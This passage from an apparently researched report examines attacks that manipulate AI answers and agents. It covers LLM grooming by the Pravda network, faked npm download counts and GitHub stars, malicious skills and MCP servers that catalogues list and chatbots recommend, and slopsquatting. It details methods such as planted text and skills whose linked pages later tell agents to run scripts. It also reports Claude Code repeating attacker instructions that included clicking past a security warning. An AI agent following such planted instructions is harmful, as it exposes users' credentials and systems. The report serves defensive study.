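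This is good evidence against the most alarming version of the grooming theory, in which volume alone changes what chatbots say about the war in general. It is weaker evidence that manipulation had little to do with the citations. An invented event has no reliable coverage, so whoever makes up the story creates the void and fills it at the same time, as Germain did with his contest. Lawfare describes how Russian campaigns repeat distinctive terms across fringe sites until AI systems pick them up, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial. A void and manipulation can therefore both explain the same answer, and they are competing explanations only if the void arose by accident.

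The harm depends on how often people ask such questions. Alyukov and colleagues think ordinary users would rarely ask them, and they want AI companies to publish aggregate data on what people ask. An agent may run into voids more often than a person does, because it breaks a task into many narrow searches. For example, a coding agent that looks up an obscure tool could easily find only one page about it, and attackers have planted fake code repositories for such searches to find.

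The wording of a question may also affect whether a chatbot cites the Pravda network. Someone who pastes in a Pravda headline will match the network's text exactly. Kurek, Bonilla and colleagues designed an audit of 10,000 prompts to test the effect of wording in *The Pravda Network and its Impacts on Large Language Models*. The prompts use the network's headlines either verbatim or reworded, and vary in whether they sound sceptical. If the verbatim headlines produce many more Pravda citations, that would support the idea that chatbots mostly find the sites by matching unusual text.

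Old-fashioned link building could also help the network. Viginum found links to the network's sites in Wikipedia articles, according to Riddle. These links probably do little for the sites' PageRank, because Wikipedia marks outside links as nofollow. But nofollow is meant for search engine ranking, and a chatbot that reads the article may still treat the linked site as a source.

### What companies have changed

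On 15 May 2026 Google rewrote the opening of its spam policies to include attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) quotes the company as saying it wanted to clarify that the policies cover all of Google Search. Sites that break them can lose their ranking or disappear from the results. The change followed the BBC's investigation but added no new rules, as PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* points out. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, Google said it was already enforcing these rules on AI answers. If so, they hadn't stopped the hot-dog page. The policies bind only websites that want to appear in Google's results, so they don't directly protect users of other companies' chatbots.

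Microsoft says it now filters known manipulation attempts, separates the user's instructions from outside content and lets Copilot users see and delete what the assistant has stored. Users can check the last of these most easily, but only if they think to look. Some model developers, including the team behind TildeOpen LLM, have removed the Pravda network's domains from their training data. But the network keeps adding domains and other sites republish its stories, so a list of blocked domains will always be incomplete.

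The most relevant test of defences so far comes from a Cornell Tech preprint. According to Truelogic's *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers; Cornell Research Reveals Detection Challenge*, a marketing agency's summary, 13 words of planted text were enough to insert a recommendation into 38% to 51% of AI agents' research sessions. The researchers found no reliable defence that did not also worsen results for users. Google released a spam update on 24 June 2026, but the test does not measure whether the update helped.

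Data voids may be one reason a good defence is so hard to build. A system that refused any claim found on only one unknown site would have stopped Germain's page, but it would also exclude the first honest report of a new software bug or a small museum's page about its own opening hours. Alyukov and colleagues suggest a milder remedy, in which the search engine marks a query as a data void and passes the warning to the chatbot. The chatbot could then still give the answer and disclose that it had found only one source.

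## Faked download counts and stars in software registries

Every package page on the JavaScript registry npm shows the package's weekly downloads. Developers and security tools often take a high count as evidence that many people have used the package without trouble. But npm counts downloads without establishing who made them, much as PageRank does with links. Attackers can inflate the count for almost nothing, and they can buy stars, which are like "likes" on the code-hosting site GitHub, for as little as ten cents each. It is much less certain that these fakes change what people install.

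### What a download count measures

An npm package is a compressed file at a public web address, and its download count rises by one whenever a person or program downloads that file. The count includes installs by developers as well as downloads by mirrors (servers that keep copies of the registry), security scanners that examine packages, and build servers, which reinstall a project's packages whenever they test the project. According to Tenable's *Download pumping*, npm's team has described its statistics as "naive by design" and makes little effort to filter out automated traffic.

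A build server's downloads are some evidence that people use a package, because somebody chose it for a project. But a project that runs its tests 50 times a day may add 50 downloads a day, while a developer who reinstalls the package from a copy saved on their computer may add none. Sonatype, a security company, put downloads from npm, PyPI and two other large registries at 9.8 trillion in one year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. That is about 1,200 for every person on Earth, so machines must account for most of them.

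PyPI's logs are more informative because they record which program made each download. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, used this information to exclude downloads by known mirrors. They acknowledge that the remaining "human" downloads may include some from build servers.

### Download pumping

The security company Tenable noticed that some new npm packages had very high download counts within hours of appearing, and that these packages also had many versions. Mirrors and scanners automatically download each new version, so an author who publishes hundreds of versions can get tens of thousands of downloads without any users. Tenable calls this download pumping. ReversingLabs names Ron Popov as the researcher who described it.

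Tenable tested the effect with three packages of its own. In the first, only the version number changed between releases. The second also had a postinstall script, which runs automatically when someone installs the package. Attackers often hide malware in such scripts, so Tenable expected more scanner activity. In the third, the script changed with every version.

| Test package | Downloads per version | Compared with the first |
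|---|---|---|
| New version number only | 135.55 | |
| Unchanging postinstall script | 141.91 | 5% more |
| Postinstall script that changed each time | 158.16 | 17% more |

There was only one package of each kind, so the small gap between the first two could be chance. The larger gap fits Tenable's explanation that scanners download more when a package looks suspicious. If so, the features that make a package look suspicious also make it look slightly more popular, and so more worth using, to everyone who reads the count.

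Attackers had already used the method for a package called ambar-src. They filled it with harmless utility code and published 428 versions in two hours. Three days later, when the download count had passed 30,000, they added a version containing malware. They eventually published 724 versions, harmless and malicious, and the package reached about 50,000 downloads. The exact timing is uncertain because Tenable also writes that the package reached 50,000 downloads within three days.

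Fifty thousand downloads over ambar-src's 724 versions come to about 69 per version, half the rate in Tenable's tests. At the test rate, the package would have had about 98,000 downloads. The attackers published their first batch at one version every 17 seconds, so a mirror that checks for updates every few minutes might have skipped most of that batch. The shortfall doesn't contradict Tenable's account, since machines could still have made all 50,000 downloads. But the test rate can't be used to estimate how many people installed the package, because subtracting the expected automatic downloads from the total would give a negative number.

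An older, simpler method is to request a package's file over and over. In 2021 the developer Andy Richardson did this with automated tools and recorded nearly a million downloads of an unused package in a week. Tenable found that the method still works. An ordinary office laptop produced 17,000 downloads in about an hour, as many as an attacker would get by pumping, or publishing many versions, with around 125 releases. But pumping also leaves a long release history that makes the project look well maintained, and its downloads come from real mirrors and scanners, so npm would probably find them harder to filter out than downloads from one laptop.

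### Packages reinstalled in a loop

A much larger case came to light in September 2026. According to Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #12* (2026), a security newsletter, the software company JFrog had spent six months tracking an npm operation it named Equation of Compromise. About two dozen packages posed as maths and finance libraries and together displayed more than 370 million downloads. The attackers had created throwaway GitHub repositories only to reinstall the packages every day. At the rate in Tenable's test, reaching 370 million by download pumping would have required publishing about 2.7 million versions.

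The newsletter says almost none of the downloads came from real people, but it doesn't explain how JFrog could tell. It also links a package called indexed-btree to the same operation. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes that package in more detail, using an analysis by the security company Checkmarx. The package imitated a genuine library called sorted-btree and recorded millions of downloads. Its malware ran only when a program used the library, not during installation, when many scanners look for malware. Checkmarx tied ten other packages to it, with names such as btree-lru-cache and mutex-forge, which don't sound like maths or finance. Only *Reputation Radar #12* connects indexed-btree to JFrog's case, and it doesn't mention the other ten.

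The two accounts also differ about the money. The Hacker News wrote on 22 September that the campaign "may have" earned about €231,000 in cryptocurrency. A day later, the newsletter reported that the attackers took about a quarter of a million euros, rounding up the sum and dropping the "may". The same kind of loss occurs when language models summarise. Neither account provides evidence that the victims chose the package because of its download count.

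### How StarScout finds fake stars

GitHub users star a repository to bookmark it or show approval. Merchants sell stars, usually in batches of at least 50, for as little as five dollars a batch. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) presents StarScout, a tool built to look for purchased stars in GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024.

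StarScout searches for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day and is never active again. The other, called lockstep, is a group of accounts that keep starring the same repositories at about the same time. A merchant can make its accounts look realistic, but it still has to deliver the stars on time, and it will usually reuse accounts for several customers. A group of accounts U and a group of repositories R are in lockstep if:

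- U contains at least n accounts and R at least m repositories
- every repository in R received stars from at least ρ × n of the accounts within some period of length Δt

He and colleagues set n = 50, m = 10, ρ = 0.5 and Δt = 30 days. These settings require at least 50 accounts and ten repositories, with each repository receiving at least 25 stars from the group within a 30-day period. The period can differ between repositories.

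The search found six million suspected fake stars in 26,254 repositories. Some of these repositories had probably not bought any stars, because fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal. Hao He and colleagues therefore kept only repositories where fake stars made up more than 10% of all stars. Each repository also needed at least one month in which it received more than 50 fake stars and these made up over half of that month's stars. This left 18,617 repositories with suspected campaigns, which had received 3.81 million suspected fake stars from 301,000 accounts.

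To see how much StarScout missed, He and colleagues tested it on a malware campaign that other researchers had already documented. It found 688 of the campaign's 847 repositories (81%) and 76% of its accounts. False alarms were harder to measure, since nobody outside GitHub can prove that a star is fake. As a substitute, the team checked how many repositories had disappeared from GitHub, and found that 90% of the suspected ones had, compared with 5% of randomly chosen repositories with at least 50 stars.

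Both checks work best for malware. GitHub deletes malicious repositories whether or not they have fake stars, so a high deletion rate is only indirect evidence that the stars were bought. The checks are also weak evidence of how well StarScout detects a start-up that buys a few hundred stars to impress investors. He et al. note that even if the tool were 99% precise, about 180 repositories would be wrongly listed, and they avoid naming any that are not obviously malicious.

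### What the campaigns promoted

He and colleagues infer that most of the campaigns promoted malware. They could not examine the deleted repositories, so they relied on the repositories' names. Common words included "crack", "bot" and "cheat", which suggest pirated software, cryptocurrency bots and game cheats. Surviving repositories with similar names often contained malware. One had 111 stars, at least 109 of them probably fake, and was described as a blockchain application, but its code stole cryptocurrency. GitHub may have removed some of the deleted repositories for breaching copyright rather than for malware.

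The evidence is more direct for the 1,783 repositories that were still online, because He and colleagues read some of them. They read all those that had reached GitHub's Trending page or had links from registry packages, plus a random sample of 299 others. In the random sample, 31% were spam or phishing (here, tricking people into downloading harmful files). Among the 229 repositories with links from registry packages, the share was just under 10%.

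Those 229 matter most for registries but make up only 1.2% of the campaigns. They were linked to 738 packages, about 70% of which had no dependents in the registry. Most fake stars therefore seem to target people who download files straight from GitHub. These stars can still mislead an agent that searches GitHub or uses a catalogue such as Context7, whose trust score draws on stars.

Purchased stars did little to attract real ones, and the benefit lasted less than two months. He and colleagues estimated this from monthly data on each repository:

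real(t) = 0.364 real(t−1) + 0.148 real(t−2) + 0.097 R(t−3) + 0.074 fake(t−1) + 0.029 fake(t−2) − 0.045 F(t−3) + fixed effects

Here real(t) and fake(t) are the logarithms of the real and fake stars gained in month t, and R and F are the logarithms of the totals up to three months earlier. The fixed effects control for lasting differences between repositories and for changes that affect all of them in a given month. Doubling the fake stars gained in one month is associated with about 5% more real stars the next month (2^0.074 = 1.05) and 2% more the month after. Doubling the real stars is associated with 29% more the next month. Doubling the total of older fake stars is associated with about 3% fewer real stars.

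These are correlations. An inexperienced owner might both buy stars and run a project that few people like, which would make buying stars look harmful in the long run. The short-term benefit could also be partly an error, because the model treats any fake star that StarScout missed as real. If a merchant delivered an order over two months and StarScout caught only the first part, the model would count the rest as new real stars.

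### Borrowed stars

A package can also display another project's stars. When authors publish a package, they can enter the address of its GitHub repository, and some registries and catalogues show that repository's stars beside the package. In starjacking, the author enters the address of somebody else's popular project, so people who look up the package see thousands of real stars that were given to different code.

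StarScout would not detect this, since real people gave the stars to a real project. Only the link between the package and the repository is false, so a registry has to check that the package's publisher controls the repository or that the package was built from its code. Comparing names won't work, because a project may legitimately publish dozens of packages from one repository.

### Two field experiments

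Shen and colleagues tested whether raising these numbers brings real packages more users and found no detectable effect, which suggests that developers don't follow the numbers closely.

The first experiment used 622 Python packages that had just appeared on PyPI in April 2023 and had public GitHub repositories. The researchers chose 100 at random and asked people they knew to star the repositories, which added about 20 stars to each. For 25 of the 100, they also bought 50 stars each from an online shop, bringing the typical increase to 69. Most of the repositories had started with none. The researchers then compared downloads at five dates up to October and found no significant difference between the packages with added stars and the rest. The repositories with added stars also did not receive more code contributions or problem reports. GitHub appears to have later removed the purchased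 stars.

In the second experiment, a script downloaded 4,823 randomly chosen packages 100 times each, and another 19,142 packages served as a comparison. The script raised the typical package's total from about 20 downloads to about 100. The gap between the two groups then stayed at 72 to 75 downloads for four months, with an estimated daily change of zero (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 0.1). It would have kept growing if the higher count had attracted users.

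This is strong evidence about the typical package, since the experiment was randomised and the interval is very narrow. It is much weaker evidence about the average, because a few hugely popular packages dominate it and its confidence interval runs from 2,513 fewer downloads a day to 4,211 more. An attacker may also need only one victim, and the typical package's download count would not change if fake downloads persuaded a single cryptocurrency exchange to install a package.

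The manipulations were also small, for ethical reasons. A hundred downloads is tiny compared with the average of about 15 million displayed for each package in JFrog's case. Many developers who considered the packages in the second experiment would never have seen the higher figure, because PyPI doesn't show download counts on its package pages. npm shows them prominently. The first experiment doesn't have this problem, because GitHub shows stars prominently.

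Popularity has influenced people in other experiments, including the music experiment that researchers later repeated with language models. Shen and colleagues suggest that developers are more careful because a bad package can break their software, and because they can check its documentation and recent activity. They cite a study of a news site where fake upvotes led to more real ones on several subjects, but not on posts about information technology. Shen and colleagues' result also fits the small effect in He and colleagues' regression, because a 5% increase in real stars would be too small to notice for packages that get almost none.

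The experiments measured what people did in 2023, and Shen and colleagues warn that agents may examine packages less carefully than people do. Google Cloud describes a coding agent that helped add a malicious package to a cryptocurrency project, but does not say whether popularity influenced the choice of package.

### Hijacked packages and their real users

Attackers can take over a package that is already popular instead of faking popularity. Databricks, a data and AI company, studied about 5,400 malicious npm packages published from December 2025 to October 2026. Hijacked legitimate packages made up 7% of them but more than 99% of the recorded download exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*. Most of the hijackers used a legitimate account and left the ownership records unchanged. In one June wave, attackers republished all of one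 vendor's packages in a single day through the vendor's approved build system.

A hijacked package's download count may be accurate, but it reflects people's use of earlier versions and gives no information about the code added in the attack.

The 99% figure also depends on download counts. Databricks recorded each package's monthly downloads when it scanned the package. For a hijacked package, most of those downloads may have been of clean versions. In September 2025, for example, attackers hijacked a group of very popular npm packages, but the malicious versions were available for only about two hours, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk*.

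Of every 100 recorded downloads in the Databricks data, 99 are of hijacked packages and one is of a package that attackers created themselves. If every hijack had lasted only two hours, and the attackers' own packages had been malicious all month, the hijacked packages would account for only 0.275 malicious downloads (99/360), and the attackers' own packages for one. Downloads of the attackers' own packages may be mostly scanners and fakes, so the last row below assumes that only 5% of them were real installations.

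| Assumption | Hijacked packages | Packages made by attackers | Hijacked share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every recorded download counts | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| Hijacks last two hours | 0.275 | 1 | 22% |
| Hijacks last two hours, and 5% of downloads of attackers' packages are real | 0.275 | 0.05 | 85% |

These assumptions are only illustrative. Some hijacks lasted longer, and many projects lock their dependencies to an older version, which lowers the real exposure further. Reasonable corrections could change the result greatly in either direction, so the 99% is better read as a measure of the hijacked packages' popularity than as the share of infections they caused.

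Adding up downloads across packages can also count the same installation more than once. When one package depends on another, a single installation downloads both. Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* reports that three hijacked packages had more than 450 million weekly downloads between them, but notes that such totals overlap. The 7% figure is also unstable because it counts packages, and an attacker can publish hundreds of throwaway packages in a single campaign.

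Even brief hijacks are still dangerous. The security company Wiz estimated that the September 2025 malware reached one in ten cloud environments during its two hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Code Reached 10% of Cloud Environments*. That estimate measures where the code ended up, so it doesn't have the same weakness as a download count. It is also a reason to look for a defence that works when popular packages are hijacked.

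### Waiting before installing

The simplest such defence is a minimum-age rule, also called a cooldown, which blocks any version published in the last few days. Tenable recommends three to four days, because security companies usually detect malicious packages within two days. The npm installation tool now supports cooldowns. A cooldown would have stopped the September 2025 attack and could have protected many companies. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* cites a February 2026 report in which half of the organisations studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

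A publication date is harder to fake than a download count because the registry records it and an attacker can't backdate a version. But an attacker can publish a harmless version first and add malware later, so a minimum-age rule has to apply to each version, not just to the package. The ambar-src attackers added their malware three days after the first harmless versions. A three-day rule based on the package's age would have let the malware through almost at once, while one based on the version's age would have held it for another three days.

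Waiting helps only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. The package indexed-btree appeared on 18 June 2026 and was gone by 22 September, so it may have been available for up to three months. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that has published eight malicious packages since August 2023. Public security advisories had missed some of them, according to eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026). A company that installs a four-day-old version is trusting other people to have checked it, but it can't tell from the absence of a warning whether anyone did.

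The rule would remain at least partly effective if everyone adopted it, because automated scanners would still fetch new versions immediately, as they did in Tenable's tests. But developers were the first to notice the September 2025 attack, and such discoveries could come later if most developers waited. Malware that runs only when a program uses the library, as in indexed-btree, is especially likely to get past a scanner that concentrates on installation scripts. Those scripts are a useful clue for hijacks, since Databricks found that attackers had added or changed them in 78% of hijacked versions, but in only 4% of the packages they created themselves.

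The rule also delays security fixes. A company that waits four days for every update stays exposed for four more days to a known flaw that attackers may already be using. An exception for urgent fixes solves this, provided the company doesn't rely on the publisher's description of the release to decide what is urgent. Otherwise a hijacker could label the malicious version a security fix and skip the wait.

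## Malicious agent tools listed in public catalogues

AI agents can search for tools to add to themselves, such as skills and MCP servers, and attackers have begun to disguise malware as these tools. *AgentBaiting* (July 2026), a report by Island, which sells a secure web browser to businesses, describes FakeGit, an operation with about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers. Public catalogues carried over 600 listings for these fakes, and Claude Code, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT each offered Island's researchers one of the fakes as a usable tool.

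Good evidence shows that the malware exists and that catalogues listed it. It is much less certain how often agents fall for such fakes, because most of the evidence comes from security companies that ran only a few tests and have products to sell.

### How FakeGit works

The attackers behind FakeGit targeted developers for years before they turned to agent tools. They copy a genuine project or invent one, publish it under a believable developer's name and add a ZIP file containing malware. The README, the introductory text on a repository's front page, presents the ZIP as the normal way to install the tool. One of the attackers' accounts copied an established developer's profile almost exactly and used a name that differed by one character. Another account imitated a collection of Claude skills with more than 67,000 stars. The imitation had 63, but someone who saw it on its own could still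 have taken it for an established project.

The README of one fake described 263 tools for working with Databricks, a data platform. Its ZIP held no Databricks software, only three files: a program that runs scripts, a launcher, and a scrambled script disguised as a text file. Derp.ca, which analysed other samples from the campaign, found that such scripts lead to StealC, malware that steals passwords and active login sessions. Anyone who opened the ZIP could have seen that it didn't match the README.

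Island classified 62% of the fake skills and MCP servers as tools for businesses or for developers' internal use, and one posed as a security auditing tool. Genuine tools of this kind often run on computers that hold company passwords and customer data, which makes those computers valuable to a thief.

| Island's count | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| About 7,600 repositories | The whole operation, from about 6,600 accounts | How many fakes GitHub had already removed |
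| About 1,400 repositories | Fakes related to AI tools, agents or workflows | How many people or agents found them |
| More than 800 repositories | Fakes posing as skills or MCP servers | How many people or agents found them |
| More than 600 listings | Entries for these fakes in catalogues | How many different fakes had a listing |
| More than 14 million downloads | Files from about 200 repositories | How many were by people, and how many led to an infection |

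The figure of 14 million downloads needs the most caution. It comes from GitHub's public counter for release files, which, like npm's, doesn't show who downloaded a file. It also covers the whole operation, including repositories that didn't pose as skills or MCP servers. The three that Island gives as examples, with about 70,000 to 149,000 downloads each, posed as an HTML parser, a résumé parser and an image generator. But the total also misses many downloads, because thousands of FakeGit repositories kept the ZIP among the project's own files, where GitHub publishes no count. The Hacker News (2026) repeated the figure, and Techzine's *Fake GitHub projects lure AI agents into malware* added that not every download led to an infection. Both relied on Island's research, so neither independently confirms the figure.

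A month earlier, in June 2026, *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware* (Orchid, 2026) described a similar discovery. Orchid, a developer, had searched Bing for a personal project and found a copy of it under someone else's account. The copy had the same name, description and history, plus a new link to a ZIP file. Every few hours the attackers deleted their last change and posted it again, probably to make the project look recently updated. Orchid wrote a script to search for the same pattern and found about 10,000 repositories. GitHub took around six weeks to remove the first two that Orchid reported. The 10,000 repositories may or may not overlap with FakeGit's, but they make an operation of that size easier to believe. Island also published its full list of repositories and the fingerprints of their ZIP files, so other researchers can check the malware themselves.

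### From GitHub to an agent's recommendation

Two of Island's examples together cover the route from GitHub through a catalogue to an agent's recommendation, but Island does not follow any single fake the whole way.

The attackers presented a repository called gmail-mcp as a tool for managing company email. Its page on Glama, a catalogue of MCP servers, reproduced their installation instructions, including the link to the malicious ZIP. An agent that found both pages would have seen the same instructions on two sites, although the attackers had written them all. Other fakes were listed on LobeHub, MCP.so and MCP Market, and some of those listings also copied the README.

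Island could not determine whether the catalogues had indexed the fakes automatically or someone had submitted them by hand. The remedy depends on which happened. A catalogue that indexes GitHub automatically lets attackers get listed without submitting anything, so it would need to screen what it collects. If the attackers submitted the fakes themselves, the catalogue could have checked them at submission.

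Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended a different fake, walmart-mcp, when Island asked them for a link to a free Walmart MCP server. Gemini put it first and described it as completely free and open-source. ChatGPT listed it among three options and picked it as the best place to start. The fake's name is a likelier explanation for both answers than popularity, real or faked, because the name matched the request almost exactly and the repository had only five stars.

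Claude Code gave mixed results when Island asked it to find a free skill for cinematic prompts and give installation instructions. Its web search led through a marketplace for MCP servers to GitHub, where it looked at two repositories that seemed to fit. It recommended the harmless one, but because it relied on the malicious one's README, it also offered that repository as an alternative and repeated the attackers' instructions, which included clicking past a security warning. In other runs, Claude inspected the malicious repository's files more closely, noticed the suspicious contents and refused to recommend it.

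These tests show that the failure can happen, but not how common it is. Island published only two prompts, and both used nearly the same words as the names of repositories Island already knew to be malicious. A user who described the same need differently might never have come across the fakes. The report also leaves out the model versions and the number of runs, so it gives no failure rate. Even one failure in ten runs would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45% (95% confidence interval).

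Island argues that even occasional failures are dangerous when so many fakes are online. That is reasonable, but the danger depends on how often real requests lead to a fake. In all three published examples, a person would still have had to download and run the file. The report describes no infection that began with an agent's recommendation.

### PromptMink's clean bait

Island recommends rejecting any skill or MCP server that installs through a downloaded program, because genuine ones consist of source code and a file describing it. This check would catch the fakes in Island's examples. It would not have stopped PromptMink, a campaign that ReversingLabs described in spring 2026, because the package that a developer or agent chose was ordinary code without malware.

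The PromptMink attackers published two kinds of package on npm. The "bait" packages offered cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code. Each listed many dependencies. Most were well-known packages with millions of downloads, but at least one was a "payload" package that stole passwords and keys. npm installs dependencies automatically, so anyone who installed the bait also got the payload. A scanner that examined only the bait's own code would have found nothing malicious.

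Keeping the two apart also protected the bait's reputation when somebody discovered the malware. ReversingLabs reconstructed how this worked for @solana-launchpad/sdk, a bait package for developers who use the Solana blockchain:

1. In September 2025 the attackers published a payload called @hash-validator/v2. The bait appeared soon afterwards, and its version 1.0.2 added the payload as a dependency.
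2. ReversingLabs detected the payload from 25 September, and npm removed it on 7 October.
3. On the same day, the attackers published identical code under a new name, @validate-sdk/v2.
4. They then released a new version of the bait that depended on the renamed payload.

The bait kept its name and history throughout. The attackers also gave the renamed payload its predecessor's last version number, 1.22.11, so a package that was hours old seemed to have had many releases.

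Later payloads were harder to inspect because the attackers hid the malicious code inside compiled programs, which language models can't easily read. This made one version in February 2026 about 85 MB, up from 5 KB. That size is suspicious for a package presented as a data validator, and in March the attackers switched to a different kind of compiled file. They published more than 300 versions of 60 packages in seven months. ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea.

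On 28 February 2026, a commit (a recorded change to a project's code) added the bait to openpaw-graveyard, an automated cryptocurrency trader apparently entered in a programming contest. The commit listed Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, as co-author. The payload could then give the attackers access to users' cryptocurrency wallets.

By that date, ReversingLabs had been detecting malicious versions of the payload for more than four months, so checking the bait's dependencies against the company's findings would have exposed the problem. In ReversingLabs' demonstration of its own product, Gemini advised against installing the bait when it had access to the company's data. ReversingLabs had already analysed the package, so the demonstration doesn't show how well the product handles new malware. But it fits the earlier finding that agents often choose vulnerable versions even when a public warning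 and a patched version already exist.

### Whether agents were easier to fool than people

ReversingLabs writes that the campaign's packages tricked coding agents more successfully than they tricked people. The Hacker News (2026) quoted the claim without adding evidence.

The claim rests on two adoptions the researchers found. One is the February commit. The other dates from January 2026, when a bot called Zora wrote on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post about their work, that it had created a memecoin (a joke cryptocurrency). Zora said the bait package had a function it needed.

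Both cases involved agents, but how much this means depends on what share of such projects are built with agents. If a share s of the projects that might have used the bait were built with agents, and agents and people were equally easy to fool, the chance that two independent adoptions would both involve agents is s².

| Share of suitable projects built with agents | Chance that both adoptions involve agents, if agents are no easier to fool |
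|---|---|
| 4% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 81% |

If the share were 4%, two out of two would be strong evidence that agents are easier to fool. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found a similar rate, with explicit signs of AI involvement in 4.13% of commits to widely used packages in the first half of 2026. But that rate excludes AI use that developers didn't declare, and it comes from 5,682 repositories behind established software. People who enter a contest with an AI trading agent probably use coding agents far more often, so the bottom row is likely more realistic. In that case, the two adoptions are almost no evidence that agents are easier to fool.

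The way the cases were found is also a problem. A search of Moltbook will find agents because agents write the posts. Adoptions in private projects, by agents or by people, would leave no public trace.

The co-author line also does not establish who chose the package. It records that Claude took part in the commit, but the developer may have asked for the package by name. To test the claim, researchers would need to know how many agents and how many people considered the bait, and how many of each installed it.

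The related claim that the attackers were targeting agents is more plausible, though the evidence is again indirect. ReversingLabs cites the large number of packages and the boasts in their README files about how well each one works. It also notes that attackers can test a description on a language model before publishing it, which they can't easily do with human victims. However, a detailed and confident README would appeal to people too.

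### A skill that changed after approval

In June 2026 the security company AIR showed that an attacker can get a skill through a security scan and add the harmful part later. Its test used a skill called brand-landingpage, presented as a way to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch (The Hacker News, 2026).

AIR submitted the skill to a popular collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 stars, which accepted it after a few days. The skill could then display the collection's stars, which people had given for other work. It told agents to install a component by following the documentation on a website. AIR owned the site's address, which at first led to Google's genuine documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those used by the skill catalogue skills.sh, marked the skill as safe because they examined only the files that came with it.

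AIR promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers. Once enough people had installed it, the company replaced the linked page with one containing instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script was harmless and only sent the user's email address to AIR.

AIR counted these messages and says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. This is better evidence than FakeGit's download count in one respect, because each message means an agent followed the instructions and the script ran. But only AIR has the records, and it was launching its own skills marketplace at the time. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports the number only as the company's claim.

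The scanners' weakness is better established. Three weeks earlier, the security firm Trail of Bits had bypassed Cisco's scanner, all three scanners used by skills.sh, and the malware detector of another marketplace, ClawHub. According to The Hacker News, Trail of Bits concluded that scanners are at a disadvantage because they check a fixed package, while an attacker can keep changing it until it passes. Real attackers had also been using AIR's trick for months, submitting clean skills that fetch malware from another site.

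A minimum-age rule, which can protect against hijacked packages, would not have stopped AIR's skill. The skill's files never changed, so it grew older with a clean record. The Hacker News recommends pinning versions (refusing automatic updates), but that wouldn't have helped either, because the change happened on a web page outside the skill. A company could instead stop agents from following instructions on outside pages, or give them saved copies of those pages that somebody has checked. PromptMink's payload is easier to defend against in this respect, because npm lists every package's dependencies and a scanner can follow them.

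### Repositories with invented histories

In October 2026 Island reported another campaign, which used 88 GitHub repositories. The attackers had faked the repositories' stars, forks (copies made by other users) and commit histories, according to *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)* (Neely, 2026), a summary by an adviser on technology and AI governance. The projects kept their real functions, but their npm dependencies led to a remote access trojan, malware that lets an attacker control the victim's computer.

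A long commit history is usually a good sign that someone has looked after a project, but an attacker can fake years of commits in an afternoon. Git, the software that records commits, accepts whatever dates the author gives it.

Island's researchers picked one of the 88 repositories, an unofficial tool for connecting to the shopping platform Shopify, and asked ChatGPT for the best options. ChatGPT listed the repository among its top recommendations, and Google's AI Overview showed it too. The request was closer than the July prompts to what an ordinary user might ask. The researchers used a new session without logging in, so earlier conversations could not have influenced the answer.

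Neely concludes that AI systems can be "fooled systematically", but a test of one repository can't show that. He reports that Island acknowledged it could not tell which signal had led to the recommendation, or whether the attackers had tried to influence AI systems. Gemini listed the fake Walmart server first even though it had only five stars, so the faked popularity may have made no difference in this case either. Controlled tests that change one part of a listing at a time are a better way to find out which signals matter.

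### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes invent plausible package names, and an attacker can register those names before anyone else does. An agent that tries to install a package by one of those names may then install the attacker's, even if the attacker has done nothing to make it look credible. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (USENIX Security 2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models suggested did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The researchers also reran prompts that had produced the name of a nonexistent package, ten more times each. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, so an attacker could predict which names were worth registering. These models are now several generations old, and a current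 coding agent can check the registry before using a name, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

Checking that a package name exists doesn't help once an attacker has registered it. In an npm campaign called PhantomRaven, attackers registered names that AI assistants might invent, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hidden npm Malware Exposes New Supply Chain Weakness*. One was eslint-comments, which resembles the genuine package eslint-plugin-eslint-comments. This example is weak evidence that the attackers got their names from language models, because a person could easily make the same mistake. ESLint, which the genuine package extends, has long let users omit the "eslint-plugin-" prefix in its settings.

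The stronger case is react-codeshift, a name Eriksen traced to a language model. People copied it into skill files, so an agent that never invents names itself could still follow a file that contains it. Better models will therefore not remove the names already in such files, and somebody has to correct the files or register each name before an attacker does.

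## Experiments on how agents choose from listings

Controlled experiments can separate the signals that Island's test of ChatGPT could not. In them, rewording a tool's listing can by itself make an agent choose the tool several times as often. But selection rates depend heavily on the set-up, and most of the experiments start with the attacker's tool already among the agent's options.

### How an agent picks a tool

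A catalogue with thousands of tools won't fit into a model's context, so large systems choose in two stages. First, a search program called a retriever shortlists the few entries closest in meaning to the request. The language model then reads the shortlist and picks one tool or none.

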